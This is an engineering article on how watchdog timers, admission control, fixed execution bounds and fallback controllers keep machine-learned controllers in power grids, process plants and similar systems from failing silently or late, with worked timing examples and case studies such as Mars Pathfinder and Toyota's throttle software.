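# Watchdogs, admission control and fixed execution bounds for AI controllers in critical infrastructure

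## AI controllers and the deadlines of physical plants

Power grids, water works, chemical plants and transport systems run largely under the control of computers that read sensors and adjust valves, breakers and motors, at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. A growing number of these computers run machine-learned models. An *AI controller* is a learned model whose output sets, or helps to set, what a physical plant does. Even when its decisions are good, it can fail by producing no output, producing it too late for the plant to use, or taking computing time that other functions on the same machine need.

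Engineers guard against such failures with three mechanisms that work while the plant is running. A *watchdog* is a timer or monitor that triggers a preset response if an expected signal does not arrive in time. *Admission control* is a test the computer applies before accepting new work, to check that it can run that work without making already accepted work late. An *execution bound* is a fixed upper limit on the time, memory or number of steps that one run of a model may use. A simpler *fallback controller* backs up all three mechanisms, taking over when the AI controller is late, sends no output or exceeds its limits.

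### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the state of the plant, a computer calculates a command from the measurements, and an actuator such as a valve carries out the command. The loop repeats for as long as the plant runs. In a pressure loop, the controller compares the measured pressure with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve slightly to reduce the difference.

The *period* is the time from the start of one cycle to the start of the next. The *deadline* is the latest moment at which the loop can still use a result. A model can rarely use the whole period, because reading the sensors and sending the command also take time. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, measured AI control loops at DIII-D, a US fusion research facility. There, a model may use 0.2 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond cycle to predict an instability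 at the plasma's edge, and 15 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond cycle to shape the plasma's internal profile.

*Jitter* is variation in timing from one cycle to the next. Chen and colleagues split each cycle's response time into two parts, both of which vary:

response time = wake-up delay + service time

The wake-up delay is how late the operating system starts the cycle. The service time covers copying the inputs, running the model and copying the output back.

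*Worst-case execution time* (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take to run on given hardware, excluding any wait for a busy processor. *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical reason for wanting one: nobody can promise a cockpit warning within 100 milliseconds of a stall without knowing how long the tasks involved may take. A measured percentile can't replace this bound because it leaves out the slowest cycles. The smallest model at DIII-D took at most 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles, but at 1,000 cycles a second, the other 1% amounts to ten cycles every second. The slowest cycle took 5.3 microseconds, well within the 200-microsecond budget, but that maximum was observed in a 20-second run and is not an upper bound on later cycles.

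The effect of a late command depends on the plant. In McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros*, a collection of advice from control engineers, Peter Morgan gives a formula for how much delay can worsen a disturbance. Let θ be the deadtime, the delay before a change shows any effect, and Δt the interval between control actions. If a disturbance strikes just after a reading, the largest deviation can grow by a factor of up to (θ + Δt)/θ. For a process with 20 seconds of deadtime and a controller that acts every 4 seconds, the factor is 1.2. One missed cycle raises the interval to 8 seconds and the factor to 1.4. Morgan adds that the effect is typically smaller in practice. On a plant like this, a single late command makes control somewhat worse but is not dangerous.

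### From milliseconds to minutes

The fastest loops in infrastructure protect the grid. When a relay detects a short circuit, it sends a message across the substation's network to open a breaker. The IEC 61850-5 standard allows 3 milliseconds for the fastest class of these messages. Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, engineers at an Indian utility and a relay maker, write that modern equipment routinely meets this limit when everything works as expected. They call the longest delay under abnormal conditions one of the most important acceptance criteria, and perhaps the least understood. Any computation in that path uses part of the 3 milliseconds. In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (2025), a combined authentication and intrusion check took up to 0.88 milliseconds per message.

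Balancing supply and demand is slower. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of control involved. Governors on the generators stop a fall in frequency within seconds. Automatic generation control, a central loop in each region, then restores the normal frequency over tens of seconds to minutes; *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (2022) gives a wider range of 30 seconds to 20 minutes. The North American standard for this layer, NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, requires new data at least every six seconds. The next layer up, economic dispatch, divides the load among generators at the lowest cost. The Texas grid operator issues new dispatch targets every five minutes, according to ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), and FERC's *RTO in America* gives 5 to 15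 minutes as the usual interval in US real-time markets.

Process plants show a similar spread. Rockwell Automation's *PID Instruction Timing*, a manual page for the standard feedback formula in industrial controllers, recommends an update every second or slower for temperature and about every 250 milliseconds for pressure and flow. Only rare cases, such as tension control on an unwinding spool, need updates every 10 milliseconds or less. McMillan argues that a loop with a valve has at least a second of deadtime, so running it more often than every 0.1 seconds gains almost nothing. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a hierarchy in which a predictive controller above these loops repeatedly optimises over a forecast of the plant, and economic decisions above that controller take effect over hours or days. Mark Darby, another of McMillan's contributors,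 ran a predictive controller every 30 seconds on a process that needed 120 minutes to settle, so losing one of the 240 runs in that time would have little visible effect.

A model that needs half a second to answer is far too slow for grid protection and too slow for a typical flow loop, but fast enough for dispatch.

### Where AI sits in the plant

AI controllers that run close to the equipment are small. The usual tool for converting neural networks into control code at the DIII-D tokamak limits each network to about 3 megabytes. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller that runs on devices inside buildings and sets chilled-water valves within a fixed safety envelope. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describes a similar pattern across industry, with lightweight models in some local controllers, predictive models in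 the supervisory layers and language models typically in business networks.

One level up, learned models forecast, optimise and adjust targets. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists forecasting and real-time recommendations to operators among the uses on a grid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials on the cooling systems of two sites, where a model trained by trial and error tuned the targets of a trusted controller and never drove the equipment directly. It saved 13% at one site and 9% at the other compared with the vendor's own rules. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real deployments in its field. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a comparable split in mobile networks between a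 near-real-time controller, which hosts fast optimisation programs, and a slower one for long-term policy.

Large language models are mostly used to advise staff. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, offers a control-room tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and helps staff rank them. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents a similar alarm assistant from a US national laboratory. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping large general-purpose models as assistants whose output something else checks.

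A more active role has so far been tested mainly in simulation. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, as a supervisor above the ordinary control loops of a simulated chemical plant. The loops ran every 36 seconds, while the model's decisions were at least 15 minutes apart. The model could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but it had no direct access to the valves. Across three model families, the supervisors stabilised almost every disturbance that shut the plant down under basic control. But the simulation applied each accepted decision after a fixed three minutes, however long the model had actually taken, so the results are evidence about the quality of the decisions but not about whether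 the model can make them in time.

### Why inference time varies

A small neural network usually performs the same arithmetic on every input, so its running time should be nearly constant. Most of the variation comes from the computer running it.

General-purpose operating systems divide a processor core's time among the programs running on it. Chen and colleagues ran a network of 160,000 parameters 1,000 times a second for 20 seconds, giving it 20,000 deadlines. With one other busy program on the same core, the network missed no deadlines, and its median response time rose only from 331 to 351 microseconds. With four busy programs, it missed 19,935 deadlines, and its median response time was 5.3 seconds. The network needs about a third of the core's time. An equal share with one competitor is half, which is enough. With four competitors it is a fifth, so runs fall due faster than the core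 can finish them and the backlog grows. A test under light load would not have revealed this problem. Real-time priority, which makes the operating system run the network ahead of ordinary programs, brought the misses back to zero with all four competitors still running. The researchers' account could not obtain that priority on the facility's other AI station.

The same question arises as grid protection moves from dedicated devices onto servers. In *Design and Performance Assessment of a Virtualized IED for Digital Substations*, Alves Junior, Coury and Fernandes (2025) ran protection functions as virtual devices and found acceptable response times in real-time simulations.

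A graphics processor (GPU) does not normally interrupt a calculation that has already started, so a small urgent model may have to wait behind a large one. When Chen and colleagues added two large models to a GPU that had been meeting every deadline, 8.8% of the small-model runs scheduled at 1,000 per second were late, and giving the small models priority did not prevent this. When they moved the small models off the GPU, it sat idle between the large models' bursts of work and sometimes lowered its clock speed. One large model then missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, 104 of them at the lower speed, though it had missed none when the GPU was busier. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that dedicating a processor core to launching the GPU's work does not fully remove timing variation, because other programs on the host still affect it through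 the operating system, driver and memory they share.

Developers also tune much AI software for average speed over large batches of requests, for users who can tolerate a delay of a second. A control loop submits one input per cycle, so the slowest response matters more than the average. *Hybrid JIT-CUDA Graph Optimization for Low-Latency Large Language Model Inference* (2026) similarly notes that earlier scheduling techniques raise throughput without guaranteeing the time of any single step.

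Language models bring a further source of variation, this time in the model itself. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the total time is roughly

time to read the input + number of output tokens × time per token

and nobody knows the number of tokens in advance. Reasoning models widen the range, since they generate intermediate steps before the answer. Without a cap on the output, such a model has no useful worst-case execution time, even on a machine that does nothing else.

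### Silent, late and wrong

An AI controller may give no answer because its program has crashed or the link to it has gone down. It may answer late, using measurements that no longer describe the plant. Or it may give a wrong answer on time. When a deadline passes without a command, an outside observer cannot tell whether the command is late or will never arrive, so a watchdog responds to both cases in the same way. An execution bound stops a run that has used up its budget, so that the plant is left without an answer at a known time instead of waiting for an unknown period. Admission control helps prevent lateness caused by overload by refusing programs before they run. It would have refused some of the busy programs that overloaded the network at DIII-D.

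None of these safeguards checks whether an answer is correct, and tuning for speed can introduce errors. The GPU software at DIII-D used a faster, less precise number format by default, and with it three of the networks missed the researchers' accuracy tolerance of one part in ten thousand. One of the three was the network from the overload test, which met every deadline in that format once it had real-time priority. Errors of that size may be harmless, but a timer would not reveal them. A timer also would not catch the reasoning models in Alhazmi's simulation when they intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves. Alhazmi screened the models' proposals with fixed limits and a trial run of each setpoint change in a copy of the simulator.

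A plant's *process safety time* is the time between one of these failures and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. For example, a tank with room for another 3 cubic metres overflows after 30 seconds if its AI controller hangs with the inlet valve open and the tank fills at 0.1 cubic metres a second. A control loop with a period of one second can miss several deadlines without harm in this case, provided that detecting the fault, switching controllers and closing the valve take less than 30 seconds in total.

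A common design for the switch is the *Simplex architecture*. It has a capable but untrusted controller (here the AI controller), a simple and trusted fallback controller, and a trusted monitor that selects which one drives the plant. Belter and Głąbowski propose extending the idea to telecom networks, and Zheng and colleagues use it as the runtime layer for systems that contain large general-purpose models.

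The design requires engineers to trust the fallback and the monitor rather than the AI controller, and they justify that trust in two distinct ways, certification and verification. A *certified* component is one that its makers developed to a functional safety standard and an assessor examined against that standard. Anderson and colleagues describe aviation's counterpart, DO-178C, which sets objectives for software at five levels, from A, where a failure may cause a crash, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A *verified* component is one that somebody has shown, by proof or analysis, to have a stated property. A proof that a fallback controller never lets the tank overflow holds for the tank, valve and sensor as the proof models them. Such a proof does not make the controller certified, and a component can be certified without one. Worst-case execution time is relevant to both verification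 and certification, because it is established by analysis and aviation authorities expect to see it among the evidence for certification.

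## Watchdogs: detecting a silent or late controller

A watchdog can be very simple because it does not have to diagnose why a signal is missing, and this simplicity makes it far easier to certify than the software it monitors.

### Counter, heartbeat, timeout and response

The simplest watchdog is a counter that runs down to zero at a fixed rate, for example from 2,000 by one every millisecond. The monitored program regularly resets the counter, usually by writing to a particular hardware address. This signal is called the *heartbeat*. If 2 seconds pass without a heartbeat, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog triggers its response.

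If a program sends a heartbeat every 500 milliseconds and stops just after sending one, the failure goes undetected for the full 2 seconds. If it stops just before the next one is due, detection takes only 1.5 seconds. Designers have to plan for the longer delay.

CentOS's *About external watchdogs*, a guide to Linux in vehicles, describes how an application uses a real watchdog device. Opening the watchdog through the operating system starts the countdown, and the application then sets the timeout. After each round of its periodic work, the application writes to the device to restart the count. The write does not arrive and the timer expires if the operating system's core crashes and stops the application, if the system terminates the application after a fatal error, or if the application hangs.

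The mildest response is an interrupt, which makes the processor stop its current work and run a short emergency routine, for instance to save diagnostic data. It helps only if the processor can still run code. A stronger response uses separate circuitry to force the outputs into a preset safe state, such as heater off or valve closed. A reset restarts the whole computer, but a reset alone is a poor choice for an AI controller because the plant has no controller during the restart. It is better to switch to the fallback controller at once and restart the AI computer in the background.

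### Variants and the faults they add

A simple timeout detects only late or missing heartbeats. A program stuck in a short loop that contains the heartbeat instruction restarts the counter thousands of times a second, so the timeout never triggers. A *window watchdog* also detects heartbeats that come too early, because it accepts a heartbeat only within a set window, such as 400 to 600 milliseconds after the previous one. The lower limit is useful for neural networks because their running time hardly varies. If a network that normally needs 10 milliseconds answers in 0.1, it has probably skipped the calculation and returned an error value or an old result.

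Badly corrupted software may still send heartbeats at the right intervals. A *question-and-answer watchdog* sends the program a number and checks the reply. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), from the car industry's software standards partnership, describes a version in which the question is a random value, so a program that repeats an old answer fails. The monitoring software calculates its answer from that value and the results of its own checks, and the watchdog sends the next question only after receiving a correct answer on time. This tests the processor and the monitoring software but not the AI model. Engineers could also test the model by occasionally running it on a stored input and comparing the output with the known result, which would take one extra run per test.

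In a *multistage watchdog*, each timer that expires triggers a response and starts the next timer, so that a mild remedy comes before a drastic one. Kozelskyi, Drozd and colleagues measured the benefit in *A model for probabilistic monitoring and proactive restart of real-time operating systems*, using a small microcontroller that ran five tasks and no AI model. A software watchdog checked the other tasks' heartbeats every 100 milliseconds, and a hardware watchdog with a 2-second timeout served as backup. When the researchers froze a task, the software detected the fault in 0.11 to 0.13 seconds and restarted only that task within 0.35 seconds. A full recovery through the hardware watchdog took almost 3 seconds. If local restarts failed, the software stopped sending its own heartbeat to force the full reset.

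In a three-minute comparison, downtime fell from 4.5% to 1.88%, a cut of 58% (the paper's figure of 42% is the share that remained). Downtime fell because task restarts replaced two of the three 2.7-second hardware resets, reducing the total from 8.1 seconds to 3.4. The software also estimates the probability of a failure in advance, but these results do not show that the forecasting helps, because a plain check every 100 milliseconds would detect a frozen task about as fast.

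A watchdog also needs some independence from the computer it monitors. AUTOSAR warns that an internal watchdog running on the processor's own clock can miss a hang, because the countdown stops if the clock does, and it recommends adding an external watchdog. A separate power supply keeps the watchdog running if the computer's own supply fails. CentOS describes the same weakness in systemd, which manages services on many Linux systems. Systemd can restart a service that does not respond in time, but it depends on the main clock and stops if the operating system's kernel crashes. An AI controller that runs under such a service manager still needs a watchdog outside the computer. Functional safety standards rate designs like these by the share of dangerous faults they detect.

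### Supervising the order of steps

A single heartbeat shows only that the program passed one point. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) lets developers mark several points, called checkpoints, and applies three tests to them. AUTOSAR developed the specification only for vehicles and has not tested it for other uses, though the three tests are not specific to cars.

*Alive supervision* counts how often the program reaches a checkpoint in a set period and compares the count with an expected number, allowing a margin on either side. *Deadline supervision* checks the time between two checkpoints against a minimum and a maximum. It reports a fault as soon as the maximum has passed, without waiting for the second checkpoint. *Logical supervision* checks the order of checkpoints against a map of permitted sequences and reports any step not on the map.

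An AI controller might have checkpoints for reading the sensors, starting the model, finishing the model, checking the output's range and sending the command. Alive supervision would then confirm that the loop runs ten times a second, and deadline supervision that the model takes between 20 and 60 milliseconds. Logical supervision would catch a command sent without the range check. Logical supervision can test little inside the model, because a neural network performs the same sequence of arithmetic whether or not its output is sensible.

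According to the specification, choosing the number of checkpoints involves a trade-off. With only one checkpoint, the monitor can confirm only that the program is running cyclically and within its timing limits. The monitor can detect errors in the program's path if there is a checkpoint at every branch, but the configuration then becomes large and complex.

A monitor does not have to respond to a single failed alive check. It adds one to a counter for each failed period, subtracts one for each good period, and acts only when the count exceeds a set tolerance. This prevents it from reacting to isolated delays, but it can also miss recurring failures. With a tolerance of one, a controller that fails every second period moves the counter between zero and one indefinitely, so the monitor never acts.

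Configuration can leave another gap. If no supervision is active in an operating mode, the monitor records no failure and can keep restarting the hardware watchdog. Engineers who add an AI controller with a new operating mode therefore have to set up supervision for that mode too. When a supervision check fails, the software can force a quick reset by deliberately sending the hardware watchdog a wrong signal.

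The monitor is also a program that can stop. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, an open-source library that offers the same three tests, relies on a separate launch manager, which supervises it with alive supervision only. A simpler component thus watches a more complex one, and the chain of monitors usually ends in a hardware timer.

### The scan-cycle monitor

Many plants already have a watchdog in their *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), the rugged industrial computers that run most control loops. In each cycle, or scan, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The watchdog is a built-in timer that limits how long a scan may take.

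For the S7-1500 family, Siemens' *Zyklus- und Reaktionszeiten* (2023) gives a default limit of 150 milliseconds on non-redundant models, which engineers can set anywhere from 1 to 6,000 milliseconds. When a scan exceeds the limit, the PLC calls an error routine named OB 80, in which the plant's programmers define the response. If they have not supplied this routine, the PLC stops executing the program. Otherwise it stops only if the same scan overruns a second time. An older English edition, Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), places the second overrun one more maximum cycle time after the first. At the default setting, a PLC whose program hangs can therefore stay in operation for about 300 milliseconds before it stops.

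Engineers need to leave some slack in the limit because interruptions lengthen a scan. According to the 2014 edition, network communication at its default share of 50% can double the scan time. In the manual's example, scans take 7 to 12 milliseconds and the limit is 40. An instruction in the same edition, RE_TRIGR, restarts the countdown in the middle of a scan so that a long calculation can finish. Each use weakens the protection, because a program that restarts its own timer can run past the limit.

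The scan-cycle monitor covers only the PLC's own program. Many AI controllers run on a separate server and send their commands over a network. If the server stops sending commands, the PLC keeps using the last value it received. Its scans still take their normal time, so the monitor does not trip, even when a valve is following a ten-minute-old command. The PLC's program therefore has to check the age of the commands itself.

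### From heartbeats to fresh outputs

A heartbeat from the AI controller's process is easy to monitor but is weak evidence that the controller is working. Programs often send it from a separate thread, which keeps running while the model's thread waits for a hung GPU. Even a heartbeat sent after each completed run can mislead. The overloaded network at DIII-D was still finishing hundreds of runs a second while its answers arrived seconds late, so a watchdog that checked only for heartbeats would not have tripped. Android Open Source Project's *Health monitoring*, a guide for vehicle software, uses separate fields to report whether services are alive and whether their heartbeats arrive on time.

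The output itself is better evidence if each command carries a sequence number and the timestamp of the sensor reading it is based on. The watchdog can then use the sequence number to detect repeated, missing and out-of-order messages, and the timestamp to detect commands based on old data. The time of sending is not enough to detect old data, because a command sent a millisecond ago may be based on a reading from five seconds earlier.

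If the AI server's clock differs from the PLC's by 200 milliseconds, the PLC can mistake an old command for a fresh one, or the reverse. To avoid this, the PLC can stamp each reading with the time on its own clock, and the AI controller can return that stamp unchanged with the command. The PLC can then calculate the command's age without relying on any other clock.

A freshness check on the PLC, or on another trusted computer, could look like this:

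```
accepted = none
last_seq = 0

every control cycle:
    now = own clock
    m   = newest message from the AI controller, if any

    if m exists and m.seq > last_seq
           and 0 <= now - m.sensor_time <= MAX_AGE:
        accepted = m
        last_seq = m.seq

    if accepted exists and now - accepted.sensor_time <= MAX_AGE:
        use accepted.command
    else:
        switch to the fallback controller and stay there
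```

Suppose the AI controller sends a command every 100 milliseconds, each command arrives 50 milliseconds after its sensor reading, and MAX_AGE is 300 milliseconds. When messages stop, the last command is 150 and then 250 milliseconds old at the next two cycles, so the PLC still uses it. At the third cycle it is 350 milliseconds old and the fallback takes over. If the AI controller restarts and its count begins again from one, its commands fail the sequence test, so it cannot regain control by accident. A production version would also have to handle the sequence counter returning to zero after it reaches its maximum.

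The check accepts a wrong command if its timestamp is fresh. It also accepts a command based on a frozen sensor if the PLC keeps putting new timestamps on the old reading. A corrupted message may cause a needless switch, so AUTOSAR requires protection against transmission errors on the links that carry health information. The check works only while the PLC's program is running, so the scan-cycle monitor is still needed as a backup.

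A language model used as a supervisor may take minutes to produce a valid answer, so its watchdog could treat each new token as a heartbeat and detect a crashed server within seconds. But a model that never stops generating would keep sending heartbeats, so the watchdog also needs a deadline for the complete answer.

### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout trips on ordinary delays. These false trips have a cost, since the fallback usually controls the plant less well and every switch disturbs it. A long timeout uses up the time left for a response. CentOS expresses the constraint as an inequality:

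detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time

The fault-tolerant time is the automotive counterpart of process safety time, and the plant sets it.

Suppose an AI controller owes a command every 100 milliseconds, or N = 864,000 a day, and a fraction p = 0.001 of them miss their deadline. The watchdog trips after n misses in a row. Let q be the probability that another miss follows a miss. The expected number of false trips is then

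false trips per day = N × p × (1 − q) × qⁿ⁻¹

If delays are independent, one miss doesn't make the next more likely, so q equals p. If delays come in bursts, q is larger. The table compares independent delays with bursts in which q is 0.5 and the average length is only two commands. The overall share of missed deadlines is the same in both cases.

| Misses before a trip | Longest detection time | False trips per day, independent delays | False trips per day, delays in bursts |
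|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 863 | 432 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.86 | 216 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.0009 (one in 3 years) | 108 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | practically none | 27 |
| 10 | 1 s | practically none | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2 s | practically none | 0.0008 (one in 3 years) |

An engineer who measured only the average miss rate and assumed that misses were independent would set the watchdog to trip after three misses and expect one false trip in three years. If the misses came in bursts, the plant would have 108 false trips a day, and operators would have good reason to lengthen the timeout or turn the watchdog off. To get back to one false trip in three years, the watchdog would have to wait for 20 misses, which would increase detection time from 0.3 seconds to 2 seconds.

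It is more realistic to assume that misses come in bursts, because the causes of delay tend to last longer than one cycle. At DIII-D, for example, most of one large model's missed deadlines came while the GPU was running at a reduced clock speed. Network congestion and competing programs have similar effects. Engineers should therefore record both the number of misses and the length of each run of misses under the heaviest load they expect. Kozelskyi and colleagues list sensitivity to the threshold, and the need to tune it for each hardware platform, among the limitations of their method.

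A 2-second timeout is short enough for a tank that takes 30 seconds to overflow, but no timeout will work for a process with only half a second to spare. In that case, engineers have to remove the causes of the bursts or keep the AI controller out of that loop. When the process allows more time, they can use a two-stage watchdog that raises an alarm after three misses, while the plant holds the last command, and switches to the fallback after 20.

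### The Mars Pathfinder resets

The computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder began resetting itself in July 1997, the month the spacecraft landed. The Associated Press article *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported the second reset in just over three days. A NASA spokeswoman compared the problem to asking a personal computer to do too many things at once. Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, gave a more exact explanation in *What really happened on Mars*.

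The spacecraft's data bus, which linked its computer to its instruments, ran in 125-millisecond cycles. One high-priority task distributed the data from each cycle. Another set up the next cycle and checked that the distribution task had finished. The distribution task shared a software lock with a low-priority task that handled weather data, and only one of them could hold the lock at a time.

Occasionally, medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then had to wait for the lock, which the weather task could not release until the medium-priority tasks let it run again. Engineers call this *priority inversion*, because less urgent work blocks more urgent work. When the scheduling task found the distribution task unfinished, it declared an error and the computer reset.

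Later retellings describe the detector differently. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* describes a watchdog timer that went off, and Woehr (1999), in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, mentions a "watchdog thread". In Reeves's account, one task checked on another at a fixed point in every cycle, which resembles AUTOSAR's deadline supervision more than a countdown timer. The check identified the late task within the same cycle.

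Each reset preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. The engineers reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours by repeating the same activities on a duplicate system in the laboratory, helped by a logging tool they had left in the flight software. They fixed it by switching on *priority inheritance*, which makes a task that holds a lock temporarily take on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock.

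The detection worked as designed, and the team had built and tested the system to survive several resets during the descent to Mars. But a reset could not remove the cause, so the fault returned whenever the same load recurred. The engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and their pre-launch tests had not covered data rates as high as those on Mars.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

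A more contentious case concerns what a watchdog should monitor. After drivers reported that Toyota cars had accelerated without their command, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle system. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that would explain large unintended throttle openings, but said this did not prove that such a fault could not occur.

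In October 2013 Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code, testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Barr said that a routine driven by a hardware timer restarted the watchdog. This routine could keep running after individual tasks had stopped, including the one that calculated the throttle position, so the watchdog could not reliably detect that task's failure. Barr concluded that a software failure had probably caused the crash. Toyota denied this and argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages.

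NASA had looked for a fault that would explain the reported events, while Barr described a failure that the watchdog would miss, so both can be right. The verdict does not establish as an engineering fact that a task stopped in the crashed car, but Barr's criticism of the watchdog does not depend on whether one did. A heartbeat from a timer routine, or from a separate thread of an AI controller, shows only that the timer or thread is running.

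## Fixed execution bounds: limiting how long and in what profile a model runs

Engineers can't set a sensible watchdog timeout without knowing how long a healthy run of the model may take. An execution bound supplies that number, provided the computer enforces it. The bound is valid only under the conditions in which the engineers established it, such as a particular model version, input size and processor. The model's *execution profile* lists these conditions, along with the time budget and the permitted rate. If somebody feeds the model larger images or installs an update, the model is running outside its profile and its bound is no longer known.

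### What has to stay fixed

The easiest model to bound is a plain feed-forward network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers. It does the same arithmetic for every input of a given size, so engineers fix the input's dimensions and the *batch size*, the number of inputs processed together, which is normally one in a control loop. Models that repeat a step until a condition holds, such as the answer no longer improving, need a fixed maximum number of repetitions.

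Run time also varies because programs often request memory as they need it, and the operating system takes longer to grant some requests than others. *ANIRA* (2025), a study of neural networks in live audio, tested three common inference engines, the software that runs a trained network. All three performed operations that are unsafe in real-time code, including requesting memory mid-run. LibTorch had the most violations. It also made threads wait for one another, and with one model it opened files and paused during the first run. Engineers can avoid much of this by reserving all the memory at start-up and running the model several times before connecting it to the plant.

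The model version, compiler, driver and number format also have to stay fixed. Two model versions with identical layers can take different amounts of time to run if the compiler arranges their calculations differently. An update to any of the four should therefore trigger a new timing analysis.

A fixed model runs in predictable time only if the hardware is predictable too. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports a test of generated code with no branches or variable-length loops on an NVIDIA GPU. Over ten runs, the network's first layer took between 0.32 and 0.33 milliseconds, but the whole network took between 16.3 and 53.95 milliseconds. The paper attributes the variation to the hardware and concludes that nobody can guarantee a worst-case execution time on such processors, because their internal workings are not public.

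### Ways to obtain a bound

*Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) lists static analysis, measurement and a hybrid of the two as the usual methods for estimating worst-case execution time.

Static analysis calculates the bound from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. If the analysis cannot determine whether data will be in fast or slow memory, it assumes the slow case. The resulting bound is safe if the processor model is right, but it is often much longer than any real run. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) applied the method to Patmos, a research processor built for timing analysis. At 50 megahertz, the bound for a network was 752 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers and 30,381 milliseconds with floating-point numbers, about 40 times as long. The number format, which also affects accuracy,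 can therefore determine whether a model's bound fits within the control loop's time limit.

More recent work extends static analysis to faster processors. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide a network's calculations among several processor cores in an order fixed in advance. The ACETONE tool, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, generates ordinary C code, and the researchers checked the result by timing analysis and experiment.

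Measurement is the most common method in industry because it needs only the hardware and a stopwatch. Engineers run the model many times and add a margin to a high percentile or to the longest time. The longest time observed is still not a worst case, as the DIII-D measurements showed, but statistics can indicate how much risk remains. If n independent runs all stay below a limit, the 95% confidence bound on the probability p of exceeding it comes from

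(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 runs without an overrun, the probability p of an overrun on any given run could still be as high as 0.00006. At 100 runs a second, that would mean about 518 overruns a day.

The formula also assumes that the plant's computer will behave as it did in the test. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* shows that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers ran an image-recognition network 50,000 times on a quiet machine and saw no extreme delays. They then repeated the test while other programs read files and used memory on other processor cores. The median run still took only 0.83 milliseconds, but the gap between the fastest and slowest runs grew to 97.99 milliseconds. Doubling the slowest time from the quiet test would have set the bound far too low.

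Probabilistic methods try to estimate the runs that testing did not reach. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, describes how quickly the slowest times thin out. Engineers choose a high threshold and fit a curve to the times above it. For those times, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so the fitted times have a maximum. If ξ is zero or positive, they have none.

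*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) compares this method with a simple margin. The system estimates body positions from radar and has several operating profiles. Each profile has its own time bound, set 5% above the 99.9th percentile of measured run times. The researchers fitted curves to the run times of 10,000 frames per profile and found ξ between −0.12 and −0.08. The time that one run in a million would exceed was 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above the simple bound, so the margin was slightly too small for that level. Even one run in a million is about nine a day at 100 runs a second. The paper describes its timing guarantee as an empirical property of the evaluated recordings, not a proof.

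*Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) found such predictions more accurate for running neural networks than for training them. But even a good fit describes only the conditions of the test. A curve fitted to the quiet runs in the GPU experiment would have contained no information about the 98-millisecond stall. For a loop in which a late command is dangerous, static analysis on simple hardware is stronger evidence than measurement. Measurement with a margin can be enough where a trusted mechanism cuts off overruns and the plant can tolerate a missed output.

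### Designs for predictable inference

Hardware designers can make a processor slower but easier to analyse. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source processor for neural networks in which each worker core can reach only its own local memory, so no worker core can delay another. A management core moves data between these memories and the main memory on a schedule set before the program runs. The schedule works only if the network's data flow is the same for every input, which is true of standard image networks but not of those that skip calculations depending on the input.

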